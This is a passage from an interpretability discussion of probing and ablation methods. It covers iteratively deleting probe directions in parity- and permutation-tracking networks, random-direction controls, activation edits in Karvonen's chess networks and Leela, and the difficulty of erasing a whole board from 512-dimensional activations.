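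Jiang trained small networks, including transformers and recurrent networks, on tasks that require keeping track of something, such as whether the bits read so far contain an odd number of ones. After deleting the probe's direction from the activations, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's.

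A better test is to delete the probe's direction, fit a new probe, delete that probe's direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all these directions while the network runs shows whether it needs the information in linear form. Removing many directions can harm a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also removed the same number of random directions.

Deleting one direction had lowered the networks' performance by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and another that tracks a sequence of permutations, which suggested that they didn't use the information. But removing the full set of directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while removing random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. This shows that the networks did use the information. Some of these sets were incomplete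 because Jiang stopped at 100 directions, and removing even a complete set doesn't show whether the network holds the information in a non-linear form.

Karvonen avoids part of this problem by not trying to delete anything. The edits push the activations far enough that the probe no longer detects a pawn on c2, and the network's moves change to match. This shows that the direction can influence the network's choice, even if other copies of the information exist, but not that the network needs that direction or normally uses it. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the output as expected, but through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

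The same limit applies to small effects in Leela. If zeroing the one attention weight has little effect on a puzzle, other heads may carry the same information, so the result isn't evidence that Leela fails to look ahead there. Lin and colleagues remove single features from BT4 to trace what supports a move, and a feature whose removal has little effect may also have a copy elsewhere.

Erasing the whole board from the activations of Karvonen's networks would be difficult. A probe with 13 classes can use up to 12 independent directions for one square, so 64 squares could use 768, but the activations have only 512 dimensions. Removing every direction the probes read might therefore remove everything else in the activations too. Erasing one square at a time would be more informative. One could then refit that square's probe to check that the information is gone, and compare the effect on moves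 involving the square with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.
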